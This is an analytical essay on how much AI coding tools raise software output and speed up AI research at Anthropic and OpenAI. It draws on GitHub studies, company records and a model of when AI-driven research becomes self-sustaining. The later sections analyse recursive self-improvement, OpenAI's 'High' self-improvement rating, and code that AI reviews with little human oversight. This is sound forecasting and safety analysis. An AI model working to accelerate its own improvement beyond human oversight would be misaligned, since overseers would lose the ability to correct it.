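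Developers on GitHub save related changes together in commits and propose commits to a project through pull requests. From time to time, someone packages the project as a numbered release. The table shows how much each tool raised output at each stage, 21 to 30 weeks after a developer adopted it.

| Stage | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% | 658% | 1,628% |
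| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 179% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | 148% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 53% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | not estimated | 30% |

The last column adds up separate estimates, so no single group of developers achieved those totals. Demirer and colleagues put the cumulative gain in commits at about 40% with autocomplete, 140% with supervised agents added, and 180% with autonomous agents added as well. Comparing that 180% with the 30% gain in releases overstates the loss a little, because autonomous agents cannot publish releases and the study counts their effect on releases as zero. Without autonomous agents, the totals are 145% more commits and 30% more releases.

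Wordy AI code may inflate the first row, but it cannot explain why the gain keeps shrinking between commits and releases.

### Could the design mislead?

Developers often try a new tool at the start of a busy stretch of work, which can make the tool look more useful than it is. Demirer and colleagues therefore matched each adopter with a developer who had been active on the same date a year earlier, and compared how the two developers' output changed. They chose matches from the previous year because many apparent non-adopters in 2025 were probably using AI in private.

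To check the method, the researchers applied it to two products without AI. Subscribing to GitHub Pro, a paid account, had no lasting effect on commits. Adopting Docker, a tool for packaging software, was associated with a lasting rise of 23%. Even if that whole increase were bias, it would explain only about a fifth of the 109% rise with supervised agents. The 36% rise with autocomplete is also not far from the 26% that randomised trials of the same kind of tool found.

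The percentages describe the average developer's increase, not the increase in total output. A hobbyist who goes from one commit a week to two counts as much as a professional who goes from 20 to 40. With supervised agents, the least active quarter of developers made 217% more commits and the most active quarter 62% more.

The estimate for releases covers only developers who had released something in the 11 weeks before they adopted the tool, or 2,800 of about 17,000 Claude Code users. It excludes people who published their first program thanks to AI, so the study could understate the rise in releases across all developers.

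The study also covers only public code. According to GitHub's internal data for November 2025, the public traces identify 24% of the people who used its autonomous agent. Those people did 73% of their agent work in public, so the study probably describes them well. But it leaves out people who use AI only on private code, and most of the software that companies write for themselves.

### Amdahl's law

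In 1967 the computer engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a job helps only as much as that part matters to the whole. People now call this Amdahl's law. If a part takes up a share p of the time and becomes s times faster, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

Suppose a project takes 100 hours, 30 on coding and 70 on deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and releasing. The table shows what happens as coding gets faster and nothing else changes.

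| Coding speed | Hours of coding | Hours of other work | Overall speed-up | Other work as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1x | 30 | 70 | 1x | 70% |
| 2x | 15 | 70 | 1.18x | 82% |
| 10x | 3 | 70 | 1.37x | 96% |
| 100x | 0.3 | 70 | 1.42x | nearly 100% |

Making coding ten times faster makes the project only 1.37 times faster. Even if coding took no time, the project would be only about 1.43 times faster (1/0.7), because the other 70% of the work would remain. Once coding is down to three hours, another tenfold speedup would save less than three hours, while making the other work 10% faster would save more than six.

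Amdahl's law assumes that a project needs the same mix of work however fast coding becomes. The Cobb-Douglas formula that METR used for Anthropic gives a higher uplift because it assumes that writing more code can make up for a shortage of other work. If coding is half the work and becomes eight times faster, Cobb-Douglas gives an uplift of 2.83x and Amdahl's law gives 1.78x.

Demirer and colleagues estimated how far such substitution goes in practice. They used a formula in which an "elasticity of substitution" of 1 corresponds to Cobb-Douglas and 0 means that code and human effort are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. The autocomplete results fit best with a value of 0.25. In the fitted model, if output at one stage grows by a factor A and human effort stays the same, output at the next stage grows by

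(0.75 × A^−3 + 0.25)^(−1/3).

However large A becomes, this never exceeds 1.59. The model has five such steps between lines of code and releases, and across all five, unlimited code would raise releases by only about 9%. Supervised agents raised them by 20%, so if the model is roughly right, the agents must also have helped with the later steps. Demirer and colleagues reach the same conclusion from the intermediate stages, where agents did better than the model predicts for a tool that only writes code. They describe the model as highly stylised, and it rests on the results of one tool, so the 0.25 is only suggestive.

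Code may substitute for other work more easily in research than in commercial software. When code takes little effort to write, a researcher can sometimes try 20 variants instead of thinking hard about which one will work, but a company cannot replace a security review by writing more code.

### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. The company paid for unlimited use of coding tools and gave researchers its records. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

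The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The company's own measure rose by a factor of 2.31.

Not all of this was due to AI. When He and colleagues compared each developer with coworkers in the same month, their main estimate was a 46% gain from AI. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with developers who had not yet adopted AI, gave average gains of 14% and 18%, neither significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use, but they accept that its size is uncertain.

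An official target also gives people a reason to game it, for example by splitting their work into more pieces. That doesn't seem to have happened, since the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. Bug fixes rose the most, to 2.6 times their earlier number, but nobody could tell whether they repaired old faults or new ones that AI had introduced. He and colleagues also had no record of what the company released, so its customers may have received much less than double the software they got before.

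Adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects begun since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, where the effect was not statistically significant. This fits METR's first trial, in which AI slowed developers down on old, large projects.

Review became the bottleneck. The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share in which a reviewer wrote at least one comment fell from 39% to 21%, and many of the rest were approved without comment. Meanwhile, the share that an AI reviewed rose from 19% to 84%.

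Delays grew during 2025, then eased because the company let more of its code skip proper human review. The reviewers had not become faster. Among changes that did get a proper human review, the slowest tenth took at least 73 hours to finish in 2026, compared with 63 hours before the surge in code.

So far, developers have not had to undo a larger share of changes than before. But that measure would not capture faults that take months to surface, or code that has become harder to maintain because nobody read it closely.

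Code gets little review elsewhere too. *On Autopilot?* (2026) finds that 79% of the merged open-source pull requests that people wrote with AI had no review or comment from anyone else. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looks at 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers. In their public projects, people reviewed about 80% of pull requests written without AI, and the rate was typically 8 percentage points lower for those written with AI. That gap disappears when every contributor counts equally, so a few prolific people probably account for it. Comments per thousand lines fell for both kinds of code.

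Automatic testing is also under strain. An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly cites an analysis by CircleCI, which sells a service that builds and tests code. Across thousands of teams, activity on the service rose by 59%, but the median team's activity on its main branch, the version it releases from, fell by 7%. Only 70.8% of builds succeeded, the lowest rate in five years. The article also reports that Fiona Fung, a director of engineering for Claude Code at Anthropic, said in June 2026 that writing code rarely slowed her team down any more, but verification, review and security did.

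### The missing shovelware

In September 2025, Mike Judge sensibly asked why there was no flood of shovelware, or hastily made apps. Making a simple game or to-do list is nearly all coding, with little review and no committee approval, so Amdahl's law should limit the speedup less than it does for most software. If the tools were as good as their makers claimed, shovelware was one of the first places to look for the effect.

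Judge had also timed his own work and found that AI slowed him down by a median of 21% (quoted in jmason, 2025, *Where's the Shovelware?*). The difference was not statistically significant. Judge reckoned he would need another four months of data to learn whether AI was helping or hurting, though he was sure it had not doubled his speed.

The number of new apps has since risen sharply, at least on Apple's App Store. Appfigures' *The App Store Just Logged Its Biggest Release Year* (2025) counts 424,000 new apps in 2023, the fewest since 2012, and 557,000 in 2025. Gizmodo's *Apple App Store Experiences Surge in New Apps Amid Vibe Coding Boom* reports 235,800 in the first three months of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier.

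Market-research firms produce most of these counts, and MacStories' *Coding Agents Are Reshaping the App Store* advises taking such figures "with a large grain of salt". But the counts that Demirer and colleagues assembled show the same surge. Before agents spread, between 30,000 and 50,000 new iPhone apps appeared each month, and in April 2026 about 100,000 did. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000. New apps on Google Play, after a long decline, recovered from 42,000 a month in January 2025 to about 60,000. The count for SourceForge, an older site for desktop programs, did not accelerate.

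On GitHub, new public projects and merged pull requests both rose above their earlier trends from early 2025. Pull requests rose more, as we would expect from the shrinking gains in the first table.

The timing of the surge supports Searls's objection that much of Judge's data stopped too early. The surge is evidence in favour of the tools, by the same reasoning that counted the earlier lack of new apps against them. It is weaker evidence that experienced developers have become faster, because some of the new apps probably come from people who could not have made one before.

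But hardly anyone uses the new apps. Demirer and colleagues added up the ratings or downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months. The totals for iPhone and Android apps were about the same in 2025 as in 2024, and those for Chrome extensions kept falling. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%.

At the start of 2025, about 21 of every 100 new iPhone apps reached ten ratings. The Decoder reports that 60% more apps came out in December 2025 than a year earlier, or 160 for every 100 before. If only 14% of those 160 reached ten ratings, that makes about 22. By this rough calculation, 60 additional apps meant only about one more app with at least ten ratings.

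The new apps may be worse than earlier ones, or they may be just as good but compete for the same users, who have no more time than before and find apps through the same search rankings. Demirer and colleagues cannot tell these explanations apart.

### A delay or a lasting limit?

If the gap between code and software is only a delay, a growing share of the gain in coding should show up in released software as AI takes over review and testing, whereas a lasting limit would keep that share about the same however good the coding tools become.

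The effect on releases, as a share of the effect on commits, was no larger for supervised agents than for autocomplete. Autocomplete raised commits by 36% and releases by 10%, a share of 28%. Supervised agents raised commits by 109% and releases by 20%, and the share was 19%. The estimates for releases are too imprecise to show that the share fell, but they don't suggest that releases are catching up with commits. Releases had not hit a fixed ceiling, since they rose about twice as much with agents as with autocomplete.

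These figures describe people who adopted agents in 2025, and the gain in releases was still growing months after adoption. The gain in commits also grew over time, and Demirer et al. infer that better models drove this increase more than practice did. Among the first users of Claude Code, the gain levelled off during mid-2025 and then jumped when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 that November. The first users of Copilot in 2022, whose model stayed the same, showed no such growth. In a separate study, He et al. found that gains grew from about 1.5 times after three months of use to about twice after nine, but could not separate the effect of practice from that of better models.

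The app stores offer the best evidence for a delay. The number of new iPhone apps grew by 24% to 30% in 2025, depending on the count, and by over 80% in early 2026. In *The shovelware cometh*, Walker (2026) interprets the rise as the end of a lag during which the models, the tools and their users all improved. That is plausible for the publishing of apps, but use of apps had not caught up by early 2026, and a better coding agent would not give people more time to try them.

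The gap could close if AI takes over code review, as it mostly did at the software company in less than a year. Whether that removed the bottleneck or only hid it depends on how many faults the AI reviewers miss. Amdahl's limit also rises as AI takes on more of the work. Speeding up 30% of a project can never make the whole more than 1.43 times faster, but speeding up 90% could make it nearly ten times faster. The limit will last only if people keep some of the remaining work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect them to keep deciding what to build and delivering it.

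On balance, the data favour a limit for the tools of 2025, and they leave open whether it will hold for later ones.

The steps are different in AI research. A researcher may run a piece of experimental code once and throw it away, so it needs less review than a product and no customers. But somebody still has to choose the experiment and interpret the result, and the experiment has to wait for computing power. The 30% rise in public releases could therefore understate or overstate the effect of the same tools inside an AI laboratory.

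## What do the AI laboratories' own records show?

If coding agents speed up AI research, the effect should appear first in the AI laboratories, which do that research and adopt new models earliest. A good record from inside a laboratory would therefore be a much better test than national statistics, whether or not it showed a speedup.

Anthropic and OpenAI published parts of their records in 2026. Most of their figures measure how much work staff hand to AI, or activity such as code written, experiments run and tasks finished. Very few measure results, meaning better models or answers to research questions.

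### Use

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged, up from the low single digits before Claude Code came out in February 2025. That figure counts only the lines Anthropic could trace to Claude. People wrote less than 20%, because the remaining lines include automatically generated files and lines by Claude that Anthropic couldn't trace. The company's leaders put Claude's share at 90% or more when they include scripts and experimental code.

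OpenAI instead measures its use of agents in hours and money. In mid-August, according to its *Research acceleration* (2026), agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour in its research organisation. Until June, agents had run for fewer hours than people worked. The median researcher's agents used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices customers pay. By October the median had risen to $2,400 a day, and the figure for the heaviest tenth of users was $23,000, according to a November update of the same title.

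An agent-workday is worth much less than a person's workday if the agent spends it watching a training run or pursuing a dead end. Spending is somewhat better evidence that the tools are valuable. At list prices, the median researcher's usage of $2,400 a day comes to more than half a million dollars a year, and OpenAI could use the same chips for something else. But OpenAI doesn't pay list prices, and researchers don't pay for their own usage.

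Press reports can make figures for AI use look like figures for research output. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* reports that "output for the typical research employee" had risen 124-fold since December. The sentence is about agent usage, and a 124-fold rise in research would be obvious, so the figure probably refers to the text that agents generated.

Anthropic also publishes an index of who does its AI research. In September 2026 it reported that Claude "led" 26% of the work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Naam notes that, on the same index, Claude collaborated on or led more than 90% of tasks and completed none autonomously. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, so the index depends on how leniently they rate Claude's role. Slightly lenient ratings wouldn't explain such a large rise, but the index measures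 how the work is divided, not how fast it is done. If Claude led a quarter of the projects and each took as long as before, the index would be about 25% and research would be no faster.

### Activity

Anthropic's engineers merged a roughly constant number of lines of code a day from 2021 to 2024. The number began to rise in 2025, when Claude started to run code as well as suggest it. By the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer was merging eight times as much as in 2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. For an eightfold rise, METR's formula from the first section gives an uplift of about 2.8x.

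Anthropic's two code figures are hard to reconcile. If each engineer merges eight times as much code as in 2024 and Claude writes 80% of it, the remaining 20% is 1.6 times everything an engineer merged in 2024. Yet one employee reported having written no code for about five months. Most likely, either Claude writes well over 80% of the code or much of the rest is generated automatically.

Some of the extra code does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated the job would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but they didn't bring Anthropic's research forward by four years, because no one would have spent four years on them.

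At OpenAI, the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, in data that go back to January 2025. This measure is closer to research than a count of lines of code, but OpenAI notes that its computing power also grew a lot over the period. If each person had twice as many chips and experiments stayed the same size, the number of experiments per person could double without any help from agents. OpenAI does not separate the effect of agents from the effect of more computing power.

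One episode suggests that chips were scarce. On August 7, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons, and in the following week the chips assigned to them for reinforcement learning fell by 59%. Work on other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity, so researchers evidently had other experiments waiting, though these may have been less valuable. When chips are scarce, faster coding may lengthen the queue for them more than it speeds up research.

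Agents seem to have removed one delay at OpenAI, the wait for help with broken experiments. Several teams used to hold office hours for colleagues with this problem, and attendance fell during 2026 until one team stopped holding them. Posts in a main technical help channel also fell, and OpenAI knows of no other human-staffed channel that took up the questions. Anthropic has a new delay because people cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it. Review therefore limits the overall speedup (Amdahl's law), as it does at other software companies.

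### How much agents can do alone

OpenAI also tracks whether its agents complete the tasks researchers give them. An AI classifier judges the outcome and estimates how long the task would have taken a person. OpenAI excludes unclear outcomes. In its September data, people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person an estimated four to eight hours. In the November update, OpenAI estimates that the success rate of agents working without help rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for two-to-four-hour tasks, and from 13% to 35% for four-to-eight-hour tasks.

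The success rate of OpenAI's AI agents on short research tasks varied greatly with the kind of work. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, gives rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 72% for answering technical questions, but only 29% for building environments for training and testing models and 25% for writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

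The mix of tasks therefore matters, and OpenAI warns that it may have changed. Suppose agents succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of everything else. If monitoring grew from 10% to 40% of tasks, the overall success rate would rise from 30% to 47% even if the agents had not improved. Those shares are invented, but monitoring was one of the uses that grew noticeably between January and August. The overall rate could also understate improvement if researchers gave better agents harder jobs of the same nominal length.

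Naam drew a much more sceptical conclusion from the September data. Even on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's agents succeeded without help only 86% of the time. He estimated the 80% time horizon on real research tasks at roughly 15 minutes for January to July, and the result for July alone was similar. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he updated the estimate with OpenAI's November data and added one for Google. The table compares his estimates with benchmark horizons, also at 80% success. The two extrapolations apply Epoch's rule of thumb to the models' ECI scores.

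| Basis | Task length at 80% success |
|---|---|
| METR's tests of Claude Mythos Preview | About 3 hours |
| Extrapolation for GPT-5.6 Sol | About 4 hours |
| Extrapolation for GPT-6 Astra | About 11 hours |
| Research tasks at OpenAI, January–July | About 15 minutes |
| Research tasks at OpenAI, November data, adjusted | About 16 minutes |
| Internal tasks at Google | About 9 minutes |

Naam himself objects that METR times skilled people who are not specialists in the task, and a specialist might be up to ten times as fast. A job that METR would rate at two and a half hours might take an OpenAI researcher 15 minutes. That could explain much of the gap between OpenAI's tasks and the extrapolated horizons, but not all of it, because Naam puts the gap at 33 times.

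The horizon also depends on the choice of 80% as the success rate. In October, agents succeeded at 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks, so the horizon at 50% success was probably around two hours. Unclear instructions and broken tools keep the 80% horizon short however capable the agents are. If these problems cause one request in ten to fail, agents must succeed at 89% of the rest to reach 80% overall. Naam adjusted for such failures and still got an 80% horizon of only 16 minutes.

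A more basic difficulty is that the horizon measures how much an agent can do alone, not how much it speeds up a researcher's work. Suppose a researcher gives an agent a task that would take the researcher four hours, spends 20 minutes explaining it, steps in twice for ten minutes each time, and spends 20 minutes checking the result. The task doesn't count towards the agent's unaided success rate, but it took an hour of the researcher's time instead of four. Naam's reading is strong evidence that research is not close to running without people, which bears on step 5 of the sceptical argument, but it is weak evidence for step 4, that the tools do not greatly speed up research today.

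### Choosing what to try

Anthropic tested whether its models could make the small decisions researchers make every day. It found 129 moments in real sessions from January to March 2026 when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour. It showed each model only the work up to that point and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's idea 51% of the time and Claude Mythos Preview's 64% of the time.

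The test favours the models, because Anthropic picked moments when the person had chosen badly. In a footnote, Anthropic reports the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's next step had been strong, and there the models won only about 20% of the time. If a share q of all decisions are detours and the rest are strong, a model wins

0.64q + 0.20(1 − q)

of the time. This exceeds one half only if q is above 68%, and researchers surely go wrong less often than that. The second set is also some reassurance that the judge doesn't simply prefer Claude's answers. The improvement from 51% to 64% on the same moments is more informative than either number alone, but it concerns what models can do, and Anthropic has not shown that researchers now take fewer detours.

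People still supplied most of the main ideas at OpenAI. iXBT, citing the November update, reports that specialists in safety and in post-training (the later stages of a model's training) credited people with all the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Specialists in the earlier stage of training said they had developed some solutions with Codex, and one said Codex had suggested important ideas. One of them thought people were still better at choosing ideas but was not at all sure this would last.

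### What the staff think they gain

In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that, on projects they would have worked on anyway, they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower. If its staff overestimated the gain by a factor of 1.5, as the developers in METR's first trial did, the true figure would be about 2.7x. That is close to the 2.8x from the count of code, though both corrections are rough.

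OpenAI asked its researchers more concretely what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's staff or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. If the alternative was no agents at all, and a team that gave up the staff would be exactly as productive as one that gave up the agents, then six people with agents would match ten without. That is an uplift of 10/6, or 1.67x, much less than Anthropic's 4x.

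The two answers together also give a rough estimate of research acceleration. If the pace of research is labour^a × computing power^(1−a), then a team that keeps its agents and gives up 30% of its chips breaks even when

1.67^a × 0.7^(1−a) = 1.

This gives *a* ≈ 0.41, so agents would raise the pace by a factor of 1.67^0.41, or about 1.23. An uplift of 4x would raise it by a factor of 4^0.41, or about 1.77.

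The 23% gain rests on the guesses of 101 people and a simple formula, and could be wrong in either direction. Teams that have built their work around agents would do worse without them for three months than teams that had never had them. A team would also let its least productive members go first, so the 40% who left might do less than 40% of the work. Still, the estimate illustrates how researchers can value their agents very highly while the pace of research rises by only about a quarter.

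### Results

The clearest research result comes from Anthropic, which gave a group of agents an open problem in AI safety, how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The strong model scored 0% if it did no better than its weak supervisor and 100% if it did as well as it would have after training on correct answers. Two researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents designed all their own experiments and reached 97% after a combined 800 hours of work and about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

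Anthropic also gives each new model a narrower test, in which the model has to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code run about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it run four times as fast. Anthropic warns against treating the 52-fold figure as a real gain in training speed, because the starting code left so much room for improvement. In both cases, agents could check their score at every step, which isn't possible for much of a laboratory's work.

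OpenAI's one figure for the pace of AI progress comes from its internal version of the ECI, on which its models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, iXBT reports. Epoch's figure for the best models is 14 points a year since late 2024. The two series start at different times, and growing computing power could explain the difference as easily as AI's help could. METR's assessment of Anthropic drew on more evidence of this kind than either company has published.

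These records would be surprising if agents were of no use in AI research, so they are evidence against the strongest form of step 4. They are much weaker evidence of how much agents speed up research, because OpenAI's record number of experiments and its spending on agents would look about the same whether research had become 20% or 80% faster.

### A "High" rating for self-improvement

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, 2026, and its safety report, *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), rated the model "High" for AI self-improvement. In a passage quoted in Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI calls Astra its first released model with this rating and places GPT-6.2 Sol, launched the same day, below High. OpenAI had also rated o3 below High in April 2025, and *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gave all three GPT-5.6 models a rating below High in July 2026.

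The levels come from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for deciding when a model needs stronger safeguards. In the April 2025 version, a model reached High if it helped as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. The next level, Critical, meant fully automated AI research, or progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months. OpenAI may have changed the wording since. By these definitions, a model can reach High by substantially helping human researchers, well short of self-sustaining acceleration.

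The rating is also a judgement about ability, and none of the tests behind it measures whether OpenAI's research became faster. In these tests, a model has to find out why past experiments failed, write faster code for a chip, cut the training time of a small language model, improve a model that has already been trained, and compete on machine-learning problems. Zvi calls the gain in training time a huge jump. He thinks the tests are too few to give a full picture but good enough when combined with experience from internal use.

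### Reasons to overstate and to understate

Both companies sell coding agents, so a claim that Claude writes most of Anthropic's code also advertises Claude Code. Investors pay more for a company that seems about to overtake its competitors. Warnings about self-improvement can also support rules that established companies can meet more easily than newcomers can. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* reports that OpenAI asked for international standards in the same post that described the dangers of self-improvement.

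The companies also have reasons to understate what their models can do. They want to keep information from rivals, which is the reason Anthropic gave for redacting METR's report. A High rating also invites closer scrutiny and alarms the public, so a company that wants to release a model has a motive to find that it falls just short of High. Zvi praises OpenAI for admitting the rating "rather than dodging".

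The most believable figures are the ones that are unflattering to the companies publishing them. Anthropic had no commercial reason to publish the test its models lost 80% of the time, and OpenAI had none to report that its agents fail at three-quarters of the code they write for serving models. Fortune (2026) called OpenAI's September account "unusually granular", and the November update added more detail. But each company chooses which figures to release. Naam complains that Anthropic has published less detail than OpenAI, and less than Google has begun to publish, while claiming more about how fast it is moving.

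## How much must AI speed up research before progress feeds on itself?

Step 5 of the sceptical argument concerns a feedback loop in which better models speed up the research that produces the next models. This loop might not sustain itself, even if Anthropic's researchers are right that they get four times as much done with AI. Research gets harder as a field advances, so each new model has to add enough help to make up for the extra difficulty. Economists have a standard formula for estimating roughly how much help is enough.

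### How research effort turns into progress

The economist Charles Jones published the formula in 1995 to explain growth in whole economies. Cunningham and colleagues apply it to algorithmic efficiency, which is the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model to a fixed level of ability. If A is algorithmic efficiency and R is research effort, then

growth rate of A = constant × R^λ × A^(−β).

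The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps. It is usually at most 1, because people working on the same problems at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If both exponents are 1, a laboratory that has doubled its efficiency needs twice the effort to keep improving at the same percentage rate.

Computer chips are the best-known case of ideas getting harder to find. The economists Nick Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb estimate in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that doubling the density of chips every two years now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. More broadly, EIG reports that the share of American workers who are inventors more than quadrupled between 1980 and 2020, yet productivity growth lagged.

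Progress is steady when growing effort exactly offsets growing difficulty. In the formula, this happens when

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of R.

Cunningham and colleagues call λ/β the return to research. With a return of 1, a laboratory that triples its effort every year also triples its efficiency every year, so its rate of progress stays constant.

A steady trend can therefore hide a growing contribution from AI. Suppose a laboratory triples its research effort one year by tripling its staff and chips. The next year it only doubles them, but AI agents make them 1.5 times as effective. Effort triples in both years, so the trend in efficiency stays straight. Outsiders would see no acceleration, although progress would have slowed without the agents.

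### A one-off doubling of effort

Suppose agents double a lab's research effort overnight and then never improve, while the lab's staff and chips keep tripling every year. The table assumes that λ and β are both 1.

| Years after agents arrive | Efficiency without agents | Efficiency with agents | Growth over the past year with agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | – |
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 5x |
| 2 | 9 | 17 | 3.4x |
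| 3 | 27 | 53 | 3.1x |

On the first day, the laboratory progresses at twice its old rate. The rate falls to 1.2 times the old one after a year and 1.06 times after two. The laboratory ends up about seven and a half months ahead of where it would have been, and its lead stops growing. If λ and β were both one half, the return would still be 1, but the rate would first jump to only about 1.4 times the old one and would fall back more slowly.

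The jump would be hard to see in public measures of ability. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's ECI score. The agents in this example would add a little over three points in the first year and about one more after that, while the best models have recently gained about 14 points a year.

Real agents improve, and each new generation can bring another jump before the last one has faded. But we can't tell from a measured speed-up whether more will follow. In *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson notes that some people read METR's finding of a doubled pace at Anthropic as a one-time jump.

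### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

To find out when progress would keep speeding up by itself, hold a laboratory's staff and computing power fixed, so that better models are the only source of extra research effort. Then follow a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency around the loop:

1. The gain makes the next model better by 0.065 ECI points, since Cunningham and colleagues estimate that efficiency and ability are related by a factor of 6.5.
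2. If each ECI point raises research effort by e per cent, effort rises by 0.065 × e per cent.
3. The extra effort raises the growth rate of efficiency by λ × 0.065 × e per cent, while the greater difficulty of the remaining ideas lowers it by β per cent.

Growth speeds up if the gain from extra effort is larger than the loss from harder ideas, which means

(λ/β) × 0.065 × e > 1.

If the return to research is 1, e must be more than about 15, meaning that each additional ECI point must increase the laboratory's research effort by more than about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 raised its research effort by that much.

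The return of 1 comes from estimates that algorithmic efficiency has tripled each year, while leading laboratories' staff and computing power for experiments have each roughly tripled too. The return of 6.5 comes from comparing models' ECI scores with the computing power used to train them. That estimate assumes that doubling efficiency improves a model as much as doubling its training compute.

Cunningham and colleagues say there is almost no direct evidence on how much each point raises research effort, so they make a rough estimate. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out alongside Claude Code in February 2025. They assume that AI gave no uplift at the start of that period and 4x at the end, the figure from Anthropic's staff survey. The average gain per point is then

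ln(4) / 16 ≈ 0.087,

or about 9%, well short of 15%. To reach the threshold over the same 16 points, research effort would have had to grow by a factor of e^(16/6.5), or roughly 12.

Even the 9% is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think 4x is very likely an overestimate, and people are only one part of research effort. In the rough formula derived earlier from OpenAI's survey, a 4x uplift for people made research about 1.77 times as fast. If total research effort rose by only that much, the gain per point was under 4%. The survey also asked about Mythos Preview rather than Opus 4.8, so the dates don't quite match.

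Anthropic's staff have since reported much larger gains. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, those who used the company's most capable internal model in October 2026 said they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as without AI. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. The reported figure of 12 equals the threshold, but the new model is presumably more than 16 points better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which would raise the threshold too. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considers these answers very weak evidence. They came from informal Slack polls that people answered with little effort.

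### An average can hide the latest gains

The 9% is an average over more than a year, and a loop that was weak in early 2025 could be strong by now. Suppose uplift rose from nothing to 1.5x over the first 11 points and from 1.5x to 4x over the last five. The gain per point would be about 4% in the first stretch and

ln(4 / 1.5) / 5 ≈ 0.196,

or about 20%, in the second. If people's uplift translated fully into research effort, the laboratory would already be past the threshold, although its average was still 9%.

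These numbers are hypothetical, but Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is probably rising. The move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. The number of ECI points it took for AI to double research effort most recently would be more useful than the average. On their numbers, it has to be 4.5 or fewer for the acceleration to sustain itself.

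### Why estimates of the loop differ

The threshold depends heavily on how fast algorithms have been improving, which is disputed. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of this rate for leading models, some covering only the first stage of training and others the whole process. The table holds growth in research effort at 3x a year.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Extra effort needed per ECI point | Rise in effort needed over 16 points |
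|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5x | 0.83 | 18% | 19x |
| 3x | 1 | 15% | 12x |
| 3.5x | 1.14 | 13% | 9x |
| 10x | 2.1 | 7% | 3x |

In the last row, a real fourfold rise in research effort would have been enough. But that row is hard to reconcile with the 6.5. Tenfold yearly growth in efficiency alone would add 15 ECI points a year, more than the best models gain in total, including from larger training runs.

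The growth rate of research effort is also uncertain. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year, and algorithmic progress has not sped up in proportion, the return to research is below 1 and the threshold is higher.

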